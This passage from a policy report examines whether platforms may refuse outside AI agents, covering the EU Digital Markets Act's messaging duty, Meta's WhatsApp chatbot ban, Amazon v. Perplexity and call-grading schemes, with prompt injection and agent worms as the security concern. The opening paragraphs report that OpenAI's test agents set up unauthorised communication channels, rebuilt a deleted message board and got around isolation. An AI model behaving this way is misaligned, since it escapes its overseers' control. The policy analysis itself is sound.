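The two cases call for different precautions. On Microsoft's network, the bad requests came from an attacker, and the agents that passed them on were otherwise ordinary, so an operator needs to find out where a request started. Microsoft Research recommends clear records of which agent told what to whom, limits on how many times agents can pass a message on, and quarantine for suspected outbreaks. The go-between's friendly questionnaire suggests that the limit on passing messages has to apply to the task as well as the text, because a rewritten message would otherwise count as new. A hijacked agent can be a useful partner again once its owner has cleaned it up.

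OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July for security reasons, which also erased the earlier message board, but new agents set up another within about a day of the tests restarting. The tendency to do this came from the model and the tasks, so each new copy had it too. A filter for injected text might also have flagged little, since many of the messages were sincere offers of help between agents with the same goal.

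For the same reason, an operator can't leave refusal to the model alone. A travel agent has some reason to resist a message that tries to hijack it, but none to turn away a peer that shares its goal. Ordinary software has to enforce limits on contact, though OpenAI's isolation failed because the agents found ways around it. The booking company should therefore also restrict contact between its own travel agents, and keep payments and private data behind checks that two cooperating agents can't approve for each other.

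Agents sharing a developer may even increase this kind of risk. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training models to work in teams. The main research model had also trained while agents were using the earlier message board. Agents from different developers would be less likely to have exactly the same bad habit, although they could still persuade each other.

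A shared developer can at least inspect all the agents and stop them. OpenAI eventually halted the tests, locked away the research model and traced much of what happened, which would have been much harder with agents from 20 companies. But it only began to stop the runs on 19 July, 11 days after the agents rebuilt their message board.

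## Encrypted messaging under the EU's Digital Markets Act

No law obliges the booking company to accept messages from the Lisbon hotel's agent. For messages between people, though, the Digital Markets Act has required WhatsApp since March 2024 to connect to rival apps that ask, and to justify any protective conditions it sets. Two small apps have connected so far. The rule is a useful model for deciding which AI agent's operator should have to justify a refusal, but a poor model for security. Encryption protects a message in transit, and prompt injection does its harm after that, when the receiving agent reads the message.

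### What Article 7 requires

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, puts extra duties on gatekeepers, the large platforms designated under it by the European Commission. Article 7 covers "number-independent interpersonal communications services", in practice apps that carry messages between people over the internet instead of the telephone network.

Paragraph 1 requires a gatekeeper to make the basic functions of its messaging service work with another provider's service, on request and free of charge. The other provider must offer such a service in the EU or intend to, so a start-up without any users can make a request. The duty binds only the gatekeeper, and a small app does not have to connect to anyone.

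Paragraph 2 lists the functions and phases them in. A gatekeeper has to open a function to rivals only if it offers that function to its own users. The European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* gives the deadlines for Meta's two services:

| Function | WhatsApp | Messenger |
|---|---|---|
| Text, images, voice messages, videos and files between two people | 7 March 2024 | 7 September 2024 |
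| The same in groups | 7 September 2025 | 7 September 2025 |
| Voice and video calls | 7 September 2027 | 7 September 2027 |

Under paragraph 4, the gatekeeper publishes a "reference offer" with its technical details and general terms, including those for encryption. Under paragraph 5, a provider can request some or all of the functions, and the gatekeeper must fulfill any "reasonable" request within three months. Article 7 doesn't define "reasonable". Under paragraph 6, the Commission can extend the deadlines in exceptional cases if the gatekeeper shows that it needs more time to connect effectively and securely.

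Paragraph 3 requires the gatekeeper to preserve its own users' level of security, including end-to-end encryption where they have it, when they write to people on other services. Paragraph 9 allows the gatekeeper to take measures to stop its partners from endangering the integrity, security and privacy of its service, but only if the measures are strictly necessary and proportionate and the gatekeeper duly justifies them. For example, if Meta wanted to audit every partner each month, it would have to explain why a lighter check wouldn't be enough, and the partner wouldn't have to prove that the audits were excessive.

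Paragraph 7 leaves users on both sides free to decide whether to use the connection. Under paragraph 8, the gatekeeper may collect and exchange with the other provider only the personal data that the connection strictly needs, and must follow EU privacy law when it does. Article 13 bars a gatekeeper from using interface design to undermine these duties and from making users' choices unduly difficult, so it can't connect to a rival and then hide the setting.

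These rules apply to very few services. Meta is the only company the European Commission has designated for messaging, according to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which reviews the DMA's first years. Article 7 covers only messages and calls involving "individual end users", so the hotel can't use it to demand that the booking company's agent answer. The Commission can add functions to the list, but only functions of messaging services, so a similar duty for agents would presumably need new legislation. WhatsApp's exclusion of rival AI chatbots is a separate dispute.

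### How WhatsApp connects to a rival app

According to Meta (2024), when someone on a partner app signs up to message WhatsApp users, the partner's server signs a token confirming that this person owns a particular identifier, such as an email address. WhatsApp verifies the signature with the partner's public key. The person's app then opens an encrypted connection to WhatsApp's servers and presents the token every time it connects.

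The partner's app encrypts each message with the Signal Protocol, which WhatsApp also uses, and only the recipient's device can decrypt it. A partner may use another compatible protocol if it can demonstrate the same security guarantees. The partner stores the photos and files its users send, and the WhatsApp app downloads them in encrypted form through a Meta server.

Meta prefers partner apps to connect directly to its servers because it can then run many of the same checks as on its own users. It also considered letting partners put their own server in between, so they wouldn't have to build WhatsApp's connection method into their apps. But Meta would then lose technical details of each connection that help it detect spam and scams, so it would expect to set extra requirements for partners that chose this option. This is roughly the reasoning paragraph 9 calls for, since Meta identifies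 what it would lose and attaches conditions instead of ruling the option out.

Conditions of this kind don't give Meta control over the other app. Meta can't guarantee what a partner does with a message after decrypting it, so it doesn't make users the same promise as it does for ordinary WhatsApp chats. Dick Brouwer, an engineering director at WhatsApp, explained why it planned a separate inbox for these chats: "We cannot offer the same level of privacy and security" (MacRumors, 2024).

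WhatsApp could still comply with paragraph 3 if the paragraph covers the protection the connection itself can provide, mainly encryption. This reading is more sensible because if "level of security" included control of both apps, no outside service could ever qualify and paragraph 1 would have no effect. Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) applies paragraph 3 this way, requiring partners to use the same level of end-to-end encryption as WhatsApp. Users then bear the risk at the other end, and they get an explanation and a choice.

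The first two partners, BirdyChat and Haiket, launched in November 2025, 20 months after the duty took effect. BirdyChat, now called Balsio, is a messenger for work, and Haiket specialises in voice messages that it transcribes as the user speaks. Group chats followed on 4 December 2026, almost 15 months after the deadline for them. *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* (Stan, 2026) reports that only Balsio supports them so far. Meta had added groups to its reference offer in time, but users couldn't use them until a partner had built its side of the connection.

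GeekRadar's *WhatsApp opens group chats to Balsio in Europe. Here’s what members share* (2026) describes group chats that include users of both services. Balsio limits these groups to 20 people. Text, photos, videos, files, replies and reactions work in both directions, but Balsio users can't send voice notes, only receive them, and nobody can make calls. Everyone in a group can see the WhatsApp members' phone numbers and the Balsio members' email addresses, including those of people they have never written to. Encryption doesn't hide these details from the group, so WhatsApp lets users choose who may add them to groups and block or report other members.

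People also have to turn the feature on in both apps, and WhatsApp leaves it off by default. If 10% of WhatsApp users turned it on (an invented figure), a Balsio user with 50 contacts on WhatsApp could reach about five of them. If she wanted a group with three particular contacts, the chance that all three had turned it on would be 0.1%, assuming they decided independently.

The opt-in default protects people who never asked for messages from other services, but it also keeps Meta's rivals small. Article 7 guarantees users a choice without specifying the default. A gatekeeper that would rather not connect can therefore use an opt-in setting as an easy way to refuse, and this is hard to challenge because each user makes the final decision.

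Take-up has been low. In Germany, 93% of people use WhatsApp, according to federal network regulator figures cited in the online retailer Galaxus's magazine, so a small messenger has an obvious reason to want access. In April 2026, the Commission's staff found that several other providers had shown interest but not connected, and thought it too soon to judge the rule's effect. Euroconsumers' *Reimagining interoperability* (2025) had already argued that there was formal compliance but little actual interconnection, and proposed a wider duty.

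### Six more months for Messenger

The Commission has considered security as a reason to delay connecting in the case of Messenger, Meta's other messaging service. In January 2024, Meta asked for six more months to open Messenger to other services. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 25.3.2024* (2024), in case DMA.100097, granted the request but rejected one of the arguments for it.

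Meta argued that it had less time to prepare Messenger than WhatsApp because it had disputed that Messenger should count as a separate service. The Commission rejected this argument, replying that it had designated both services on the same day and that Meta's hope of escaping the rule did not excuse being late.

The Commission gave the most weight to the argument about encryption. Meta was moving Messenger to end-to-end encryption by default, which required rebuilding many features. Connecting outside services at the same time could have compromised Messenger's security and delayed the encryption. Messenger also identified people through their Facebook accounts, so Meta had to create identifiers that other services could recognise. The Commission accepted that more engineers wouldn't have sped up the work much.

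The Commission also considered how much work rivals would have to do. Meta estimated that an experienced programmer who had already connected an app to WhatsApp would need about one more month per mobile operating system to add Messenger. The Commission set a new deadline of 7 September 2024 and required five monthly progress reports.

The decision is a limited precedent. It delayed the duty for everyone rather than letting Meta turn away a particular partner. The evidence came largely from Meta's request and its answers to two sets of questions. The security problem also had an expected end date, which nobody can give for prompt injection. If a gatekeeper for agents could postpone connection until prompt injection was solved, it might never have to connect.

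### Why Signal and Threema stayed out

Signal and Threema, two of the best-known privacy-focused messengers, have refused to connect to WhatsApp. Both were free to refuse without giving a reason.

WhatsApp already uses Signal's encryption protocol, so incompatible encryption can't be Signal's main problem. The fact-checking site Mimikama reports that both companies worry about metadata, such as who writes to whom and when, and about losing their users' anonymity. WhatsApp's servers can't read an encrypted message, but they have to know where to deliver it. Meta says its preferred design benefits privacy because it exposes personal data only to Meta's servers, but people who chose Signal to avoid Meta would probably disagree.

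Threema gives its own reasons for not connecting with WhatsApp. Its users have anonymous IDs, while WhatsApp relies on phone numbers, and Threema thinks a connection would reduce privacy to the weaker of the two standards. WhatsApp's code isn't public, so Threema can't check what happens to messages there. Threema would also have to build what amounts to a light version of WhatsApp into its own app.

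Threema's commercial reason is just as important. The company depends on app sales, and if WhatsApp users could write to their Threema contacts without buying Threema, fewer of them might buy it. Connecting to WhatsApp could also help sales, since new customers could leave WhatsApp without losing touch with everyone there. The lost sales may well outweigh the gains, because many of Threema's customers presumably bought the app to reach a particular group of people who already used it.

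The privacy objection is weaker for users who would knowingly accept the risk, since Threema could make the connection optional and warn them clearly, as WhatsApp does. Threema would still face the cost of building the connection and the lost sales, and it may refuse on those grounds alone. Meta may not refuse a rival's request to connect to WhatsApp on such grounds, and paragraph 9 wouldn't cover a refusal based on fear of losing users. Under the DMA, whether a company may refuse for commercial reasons therefore depends on how much power it has.

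### Did the security objections hold up?

Before the rule took effect, many experts expected it to damage encryption. An article on Columbia Engineering's website reported a consensus among cryptographers that keeping messages encrypted between different apps would be difficult, if not impossible. For example, a server that translated between two encryption systems would have to decrypt every message.

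EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported interoperability in principle but thought encrypted messaging a hard place to start. Writing before the EU formally adopted the DMA, it made three requests:

- Any service that scanned messages inside its app, or secretly added "ghost" participants to chats, should lose the right to demand a connection. Gatekeepers should also stay free to improve their security over time.
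- The Commission should be able to delay enforcement for as long as the security problems required. Meta had announced in March 2019 that it would connect and encrypt three of its own messaging products, and it still hadn't finished.
- Gatekeepers and the Commission should be able to demand information from services that wanted to connect, and nobody should enforce the duty until they had answers.

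One reply is that the industry already had a shared encryption method. Tech Policy Press points out that WhatsApp adopted the Signal Protocol in 2016 and Messenger followed, which gives competitors a reason to adopt it too. If both apps use it, no server between them has to decrypt messages. Meta built its connection this way, and both Meta and Balsio say that mixed chats are end-to-end encrypted. So the worst prediction has not come true, at least for two small partners.

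The late launches show that EFF was right about the time it would take. The solution also gave the dominant company control over the technical rules. The technology blog Educated Guesswork argues that competitors could connect more easily if all gatekeepers shared one set of protocols, and the XMPP Standards Foundation's *Detailed technical briefing* (2025) urges Meta to adopt an open standard. Agents have an advantage because A2A and MCP are already open, so a small hotel doesn't need to build a light version of the booking company's software to talk to that company's agent.

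EFF wanted stronger security exceptions and also warned that dominant companies could abuse them, using security as a "smokescreen" to keep out rivals. The burden of proof matters more when it is harder for outsiders to tell a real security reason from a false one.

### What carries over to AI agents

Suppose a booking platform became as dominant as WhatsApp, and a law modelled on Article 7 required it to accept hotels' agents. Our Lisbon hotel asks to connect, but the platform wants to refuse because the hotel's agent might send a prompt injection.

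The platform would have to show that refusal was strictly necessary, which would be hard if it had less restrictive options. For example, it could let the hotel's agent send only a price and a set of dates, as numbers in fixed fields that ordinary code checks before any model reads them. Such numbers can't contain instructions, so this would prevent injection about as well as refusing the hotel, and the hotel could still offer its room. If the hotel also needed to answer free-text questions, the platform could accept its text but give the model that reads it no access to payments or private data.

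A test of necessity therefore pushes a powerful platform to limit connections rather than refuse them. Nobody can reduce the risk of injection to zero, so the duty to connect would be meaningless if any risk justified refusal. But a platform that could never refuse would have to keep accepting messages from an agent it knew an attacker had hijacked. The test compares refusal with the next-best protection, so the platform can suspend the hijacked agent but can't shut out every unfamiliar agent.

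The platform would have to be able to act before justifying its decision. WhatsApp has three months to connect to a new partner, but a worm can spread through several agents before anyone has written a report. Paragraph 9 doesn't require a gatekeeper to get approval before taking a protective measure, and a rule for agents shouldn't either. A suspension could expire if the platform didn't support it with evidence.

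The security floor in paragraph 3 is harder to copy for AI agents. A messaging partner can meet it by using the Signal Protocol, which is a fairly clear test. An agent's resistance to prompt injection depends on how hard an attacker tries. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, resisted a fixed set of attacks far better than it resisted an automated attacker that could keep trying. A law that set a maximum attack success rate would also have to specify the attacker, and developers would then train against that attacker. Design requirements, such as sealing an agent's instruction file, would be easier to write, but A2A gives the hotel no standard way to prove it meets them.

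User choice is also a weaker justification for accepting outside messages when agents are involved. Someone who turns on third-party chats in WhatsApp mainly puts her own messages at risk. But if Maria lets her agent read messages from strangers and one of them carries a worm, her agent can infect the agents of people who trust her but chose not to accept messages from strangers. Her consent covers only the risk to herself, so an operator could reasonably restrict what her agent sends onward even if she agreed to receive the incoming message.

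### Encryption delivers an injection intact

End-to-end encryption keeps anyone between the sender and the recipient from reading a message or changing it unnoticed. It doesn't protect the recipient from a hostile or hijacked sender, which is the usual source of prompt injection.

If the hotel's agent sends a message containing an injection through a perfectly encrypted channel, the encryption works as intended and nobody can alter the message along the way. The travel agent's software then decrypts the message and passes it to the model with the injection intact. A partner could satisfy every encryption requirement in WhatsApp's reference offer and still send such a message.

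Encryption stops one kind of injection, in which someone intercepts an honest hotel's message and adds instructions to it. It also keeps outsiders from copying Maria's phone number. Operators should use it for those reasons, but encryption is not evidence that a message is safe to read.

Messaging between people has the same problem. Scams also harm the person who reads them, and Meta already looks for them in connections it can't decrypt. WhatsApp's measures against scams are therefore a better guide for agents than its encryption. But for agents, these measures would have to work faster and catch more, because a person who falls for a scam rarely sends it to everyone she knows within minutes, and she can't hand over a whole inbox by misreading one sentence.

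### Where the checks can happen

End-to-end encryption makes it harder to defend against injections by scanning messages. An email provider that can read messages can block known attacks for all its users at once, but an end-to-end encrypted platform can't, because its servers handle only scrambled text. The Signal Protocol also encrypts each message with a new key, so identical messages look different and the platform can't look for repeated copies of a worm.

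A platform could instead require apps to scan messages before encrypting them. But hostile senders would modify their apps to skip the scan, and EFF says scanning inside the app breaks the promise of end-to-end encryption. Scanning is more useful on the recipient's side, after decryption. Maria's agent can run any filter on a message addressed to it, and if the result stays on her side, nobody else learns what the hotel wrote. Sandboxes and spending limits also work on the recipient's side, and they don't depend on recognising the attack.

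When two companies connect directly through A2A, each decrypts what it receives, so the booking company can scan everything that reaches its travel agent. If a third company, such as an agent marketplace, relays the messages and can read them, it can filter attacks for small hotels that can't afford good defences, but it also sees every guest's phone number and travel dates. End-to-end encryption hides both the attacks and the guests' details from the marketplace. A lawmaker who copied paragraph 3 into a rule for agents would therefore protect guests' details but prevent the marketplace from filtering attacks, perhaps without realising it.

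Some routes of attack can also be scanned even when agents encrypt their conversations. AgentWorm, for example, spread best through skill packages, and a public marketplace can inspect the skills it offers.

An encrypted platform still has identity and metadata for direct messages. It can verify the sender, notice when an agent suddenly starts writing to dozens of strangers, and limit how many others an agent may contact in an hour. This limit would slow a worm, and the platform could enforce it without reading the messages. But the booking company's agent writes to hundreds of hotels as part of its job, so the platform would have to exempt it, even though it could spread a worm further than any other agent. The limit also would not have stopped the relay message on Microsoft's network, because each agent forwarded it to only one other.

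Recipients can partly fill the gap by reporting messages, which can give the platform the decrypted text and let it suspend the sender for everyone. This works only if somebody notices the attack. A hijacked agent is unlikely to report its attacker, so the recipient's software or a person must be able to report it.

Relying on metadata also reduces privacy, because a platform has to record who talks to whom to detect unusual patterns. Signal and Threema want to keep that information from Meta. Under Article 7, a gatekeeper may collect and exchange only the personal data strictly necessary for a connection, so it would have to show that its monitoring was part of providing the connection safely.

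Decisions based on metadata are also hard for outsiders to check. If a platform blocked the hotel's agent because its traffic resembled a worm's, the platform couldn't show a harmful message as evidence, since it had never read one, and the hotel couldn't compare its traffic with anyone else's. Someone independent would have to examine the platform's evidence. Under the DMA, that would be the Commission, which can demand a company's data and algorithms and can consult BEREC, the body of EU telecoms regulators, about a gatekeeper's reference offer.

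## When platforms refuse AI agents

Article 7 covers messaging between people, so it didn't protect AI chatbots when Meta shut them out of WhatsApp in January 2026. Italian and EU regulators instead used ordinary competition law to order Meta to let them back in. In the United States, Amazon sued to keep an AI shopping assistant out of its customers' accounts, and has so far lost. Neither dispute was decided on security grounds. Meta mostly complained of strain on its systems, and the American appeal depended on whose computer had contacted Amazon.

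### Meta's ban on rival chatbots

Businesses connect their own systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. Until January 2026, AI companies could use it like any other business. Teresa Ribera, the European Commission's head of competition policy, explained in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that people could message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke on WhatsApp, just as they could message an online travel agent.

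On 15 October 2025, Meta announced new terms that banned other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface starting 15 January. Its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed. Maria's travel agent only books travel, so it could presumably have kept answering her.

A Meta spokesperson said chatbots had "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). Meta also argued that AI companies didn't need WhatsApp to reach customers.

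Italy's competition authority acted first. It had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for giving Meta AI more prominence in WhatsApp than competing services. In November it added the new terms to the case, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend them (Italian Competition Authority, *A576*, 2025). The full investigation was due to run until 31 December 2026, according to PPC Land's *Italy opens antitrust probe into Meta over WhatsApp AI chatbot exclusion*.

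The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025 and sent Meta its objections in February. On 4 March 2026 Meta let rivals back in for a fee that Ribera described as too high for competitors to sustain. On 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) finds that, "at first sight", Meta had held a dominant position in consumer messaging apps since at least January 2023 and had abused it by refusing access to infrastructure that it had built for other companies and previously opened to them.

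The words "at first sight" appear because this is an interim order, which requires only an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. The Commission can still clear Meta later. The law firm Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* notes that the Commission had used this power only once since 2004, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. The order lasts until the final decision or June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta said it would appeal. The main investigation was still open when the Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026.

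### Did strain justify a ban?

The Commission rejected the argument that technical pressure justified the exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The design of the ban supports that conclusion. The load chatbots put on a system depends on how many messages they send, but Meta's terms sorted senders by the type of service they offered. A travel company sending a million messages a day could stay, while an AI start-up sending a thousand would have to leave. A cap on each sender's messages would have addressed the strain directly and applied to everyone.

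A fee could also have been a fair, narrower measure if Meta had based it on the cost of carrying the extra messages. Ribera gave no figures when she announced the order, but the Commission found that the fee had the same effect in practice as the ban.

Meta had a better argument when it complained that "some of the largest companies in the world" would now use a paid product for free, subsidised by the European companies that do pay (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order does give OpenAI the same free access as a start-up. Capping the fee at cost would have met this objection, but the Commission would have had to work out the cost first. Ribera defended the old terms partly by saying that Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing.

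She also argued that rivals might leave the market before the investigation ended, whereas Meta could reintroduce its terms if it won. Suppose, with invented figures, that wrongly forcing Meta to give access would cost it €10 million, and wrongly allowing the ban would cost rivals and users €90 million. Ordering access then does more good than harm on average if the chance that the ban is illegal exceeds 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. The law is stricter, because the Commission must also find an apparent infringement.

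Similar reasoning could justify suspending a single assistant on fairly weak evidence if it seemed to be spreading a self-propagating attack, since two days offline would do its developer little harm. But that reasoning wouldn't justify banning every other company's assistant while Meta kept its own.

The users' wishes are fairly clear, since people who messaged ChatGPT on WhatsApp had chosen to. Meta thought WhatsApp access unnecessary because they could still install a separate app after the ban. That argument is stronger for ChatGPT than for Luzia or Poke, which fewer people would think to look for.

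### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in "Assistant" that can shop for the user. According to the appeal ruling quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. If Maria asked it to buy a suitcase on Amazon, it would do so while logged in to her account.

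Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to interact with its store. Browsers tell websites what software they are through a line of text called a "user-agent string". Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent.

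Amazon argued that the Assistant had violated Amazon's terms of service by entering password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to stifle competition so it could promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

A precedent supported Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a third party violates the CFAA if it keeps accessing the platform after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

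On 9 March 2026, the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. It held that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation even if users had given theirs. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to reach Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit paused the ban about a week later.

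On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, the judges reasoned that the user's browser, not Perplexity, communicates directly with Amazon's servers, and that the Assistant is a tool that helps the user. Amazon was therefore unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers, so the court didn't need to decide whose permission counted. The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

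Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit isn't over, because the Ninth Circuit ruled only on the temporary ban and sent the case back to the district court.

### A legal line that doesn't track safety

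The ruling depends heavily on Comet's design. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers and logged in from there, it would be contacting Amazon directly, and the case would look much more like *Power Ventures*. The judges noted the limits of their holding, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026).

But where the browser runs makes little difference to the risk of prompt injection. An instruction hidden in a product review would reach the model through a screenshot in either design. Running the browser on Maria's computer may even be more dangerous, because that browser might also be logged in to her email and bank. A developer that wants to avoid violating the CFAA now has a reason to choose that design anyway.

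Amazon may well have a real security concern. A hijacked Assistant could order goods for a stranger, and Amazon or one of its sellers might have to refund the customer. But the CFAA claim concerned permission, so Amazon didn't have to prove that the Assistant was unsafe. The district court found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered accounts without Amazon's authorisation, but that isn't evidence of how often prompt injections succeed against the Assistant. Attack success rates or figures on fraudulent orders would have been better grounds for a refusal based on security.

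Amazon could also have taken a narrower measure by letting the Assistant search and fill a basket, then asking the customer to confirm each purchase. This would have required the Assistant to identify itself, which Perplexity declined to do. Perplexity's refusal is understandable, though, because Amazon had already ruled out Perplexity's products, and identifying the Assistant would only have made it easier to block.

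A rule could break this deadlock by requiring agents to identify themselves and forbidding large shops to block them merely for being agents. The Ninth Circuit's ruling imposes neither requirement. It removes one of Amazon's legal options but doesn't oblige Amazon to serve the Assistant. Amazon can still try to detect and block the Assistant, and Perplexity still has a reason to make it look like an ordinary shopper. This is bad for security because a shop that can't tell agents from people will also find it harder to spot a hijacked agent.

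The Ninth Circuit gave considerable weight to customers' choice to turn on the Assistant and have it act for them. But a seller who loses money to a hijacked agent had no part in that choice.

### The case for a duty to connect

The main competition argument starts from network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it. Suppose 90% of people use one messenger and the other 10% use another. The chance that two people picked at random can reach each other is 81% (0.9 × 0.9) on the larger one and 1% on the smaller one, so a ninefold lead in users becomes an 81-fold lead in possible conversations. Users of the larger messenger are then locked in, because anyone who leaves alone loses most of their contacts.

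An AI assistant is useful even to someone whose friends don't have it, so the effect on assistants is less direct. But Maria won't abandon her contacts on WhatsApp to get a better chatbot, and Meta can use its hold over messaging to steer her to its own chatbot. Ribera suspects Meta of doing this. She warned that without the order, the market might have "tipped" before the investigation ended, meaning one company would have gotten too far ahead for others to catch up.

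Agents that deal with other agents would have direct network effects. Hotels would join the booking platform with the most travellers, and travellers would use the one with the most hotels. A platform that could refuse rivals' agents without giving a reason could keep both groups to itself, even if its own agent were worse.

The reply is that forced access spreads risk to people who had no say in it. In the AgentWorm outbreak model, if a duty to accept connections raised the average from one contact per cycle to two, a worm that would otherwise die out could persist and harm even agents that gained nothing from the new connections. The platform would also suffer part of the harm from a weakness in a partner's agent that only the partner can fix.

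Yet excluding rivals creates its own security problem. If everyone on WhatsApp has to use Meta AI, an injection that works against one user may work against all of them. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working against any assistant. With a single assistant, every user has the same 10% chance of being exposed at once. With five equally popular assistants that fail independently, the average share of exposed users is still 10%, but the chance that all users are exposed falls to 0.001%. The chance that at least one assistant is vulnerable rises to 41%, so there would be more small incidents but far fewer that affect everyone. The real benefit is smaller because assistants share training methods and weaknesses.

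The risk argument is therefore strongest against a duty to allow unlimited connections. Limited connections would preserve most of the competition and create fewer chances for infection.

How a company treats its own agent can help show why it refuses outside agents. A platform worried about hijacked shopping agents should also make its own agent ask the user before paying. Some differences in treatment are legitimate, because a company can inspect and repair its own software. But if it bans every outside agent and doesn't restrict its own at all, security is probably not the only reason.

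### How far EU duties could extend

In April 2026 the Commission decided not to extend Article 7 from messaging to social networks, which would have let a person on another service keep in touch with friends on Facebook or TikTok. MLex's *Social media platform interoperability not a priority for users, EU study says* (2026) reports that a study for the Commission found no clear demand from consumers or businesses, difficulties in connecting networks with different designs and business models, and a risk of entrenching companies that were already strong. EFF's *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up* (2026) criticised the decision, arguing that connected networks would let people move to a service with better privacy without losing touch with their friends.

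Low demand is weak evidence, because few people ask for a feature they have never seen. The worry about entrenchment is more serious and resembles Meta's complaint about OpenAI. If access is free for everyone, the largest newcomers may be best placed to use it. Even if the duty had been extended to social networks, it would have connected people without giving agents a right to reach each other.

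The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded that the DMA didn't need revising, although it named AI as an area for particular attention. The review lists 23 designated services, including Amazon's marketplace and Booking.com, but Article 7 doesn't require either to accept outside agents.

Another part of the DMA already applies to AI agents. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give outside developers free access to features of its operating system. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission explained how this applies to AI assistants on Google's Android. Google's own assistant, Gemini, has full access to the phone, while rivals have had only partial access. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), people will be able to start a rival assistant by voice and have it do things in other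 apps, such as book a taxi. Google has until 1 August 2027 to carry out most of the measures.

The duty covers an assistant's connection to a phone, so it doesn't require one company's agent to answer another's. It also applies only to Google. If a rival assistant operates a shop's app on Maria's phone, the shop and the assistant's developer could end up in the same kind of dispute as Amazon and Perplexity.

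Google keeps some power to refuse AI assistants. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) explains that five of the most valuable features, including control of other apps, are open only to certified assistants. Google or a certifier it approves decides which assistants qualify. Among other conditions, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that can cause users serious and immediate harm.

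This differs sharply from the Commission's earlier decision on Apple under the same article. That decision said a gatekeeper can't restrict outsiders merely because it doesn't trust them, since nobody else can verify trust. It also said the article's exception for the system's "integrity" doesn't cover cybersecurity in general, whereas Article 7 explicitly mentions security. The Wolters Kluwer analysis calls the two decisions contradictory, but suggests the Commission may consider agents a different kind of risk from the connected devices in the Apple case.

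That would be a sensible reason, because an assistant that reads a stranger's message while it controls other apps can do far more damage than a pair of headphones. But Google competes with the assistants it certifies. "Adequately hardened" has no agreed measure, and almost any assistant will fail if the tester tries for long enough. Google could choose a test that keeps rivals waiting for months, and the Commission would struggle to prove that the test was unreasonable. The criteria have to be objective and non-discriminatory, so one safeguard would be to put Gemini through the same test and publish both results.

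The Commission gave Google a narrower power in a second decision on the same day, about sharing search data with competitors. Google may assess whether a specific recipient poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks before giving it data. Google's reasons must therefore concern that recipient, which makes it harder to use security as a pretext for excluding every rival.

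## How trust tiers could work, and who should decide

Google's certification for Android divides AI assistants into those that may control other apps and those that may not. A booking company contacted by hundreds of hotels' agents needs a similar way to sort them, and rules for promoting and demoting them. US telephone companies already grade calls. Their experience suggests that grades help only if somebody checks them, and that companies are slow to refuse traffic they earn money from.

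### How US telephone companies grade calls

The system is called STIR/SHAKEN, and it targets spoofing, in which a caller makes a false number appear on the recipient's phone. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed record containing its own name, the caller's number and one of three grades, called attestations. The recipient's phone company verifies the signature and can use the grade when it decides whether to block the call or label it as spam. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates US telephone networks, and the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) sets out the grades:

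- **A (full).** The company knows its customer and has verified that the customer may use the number.
- **B (partial).** The company knows its customer but hasn't verified the link to the number.
- **C (gateway).** The company has no relationship with the caller, for example because it is passing on a call from abroad, or it can't meet the conditions for an A or a B.

No grade depends on what the caller will say, so a fraudster who rents a number under his own name can qualify for an A. The FCC acknowledged in October 2025 that authentication can reveal a fake number but often doesn't identify the caller.

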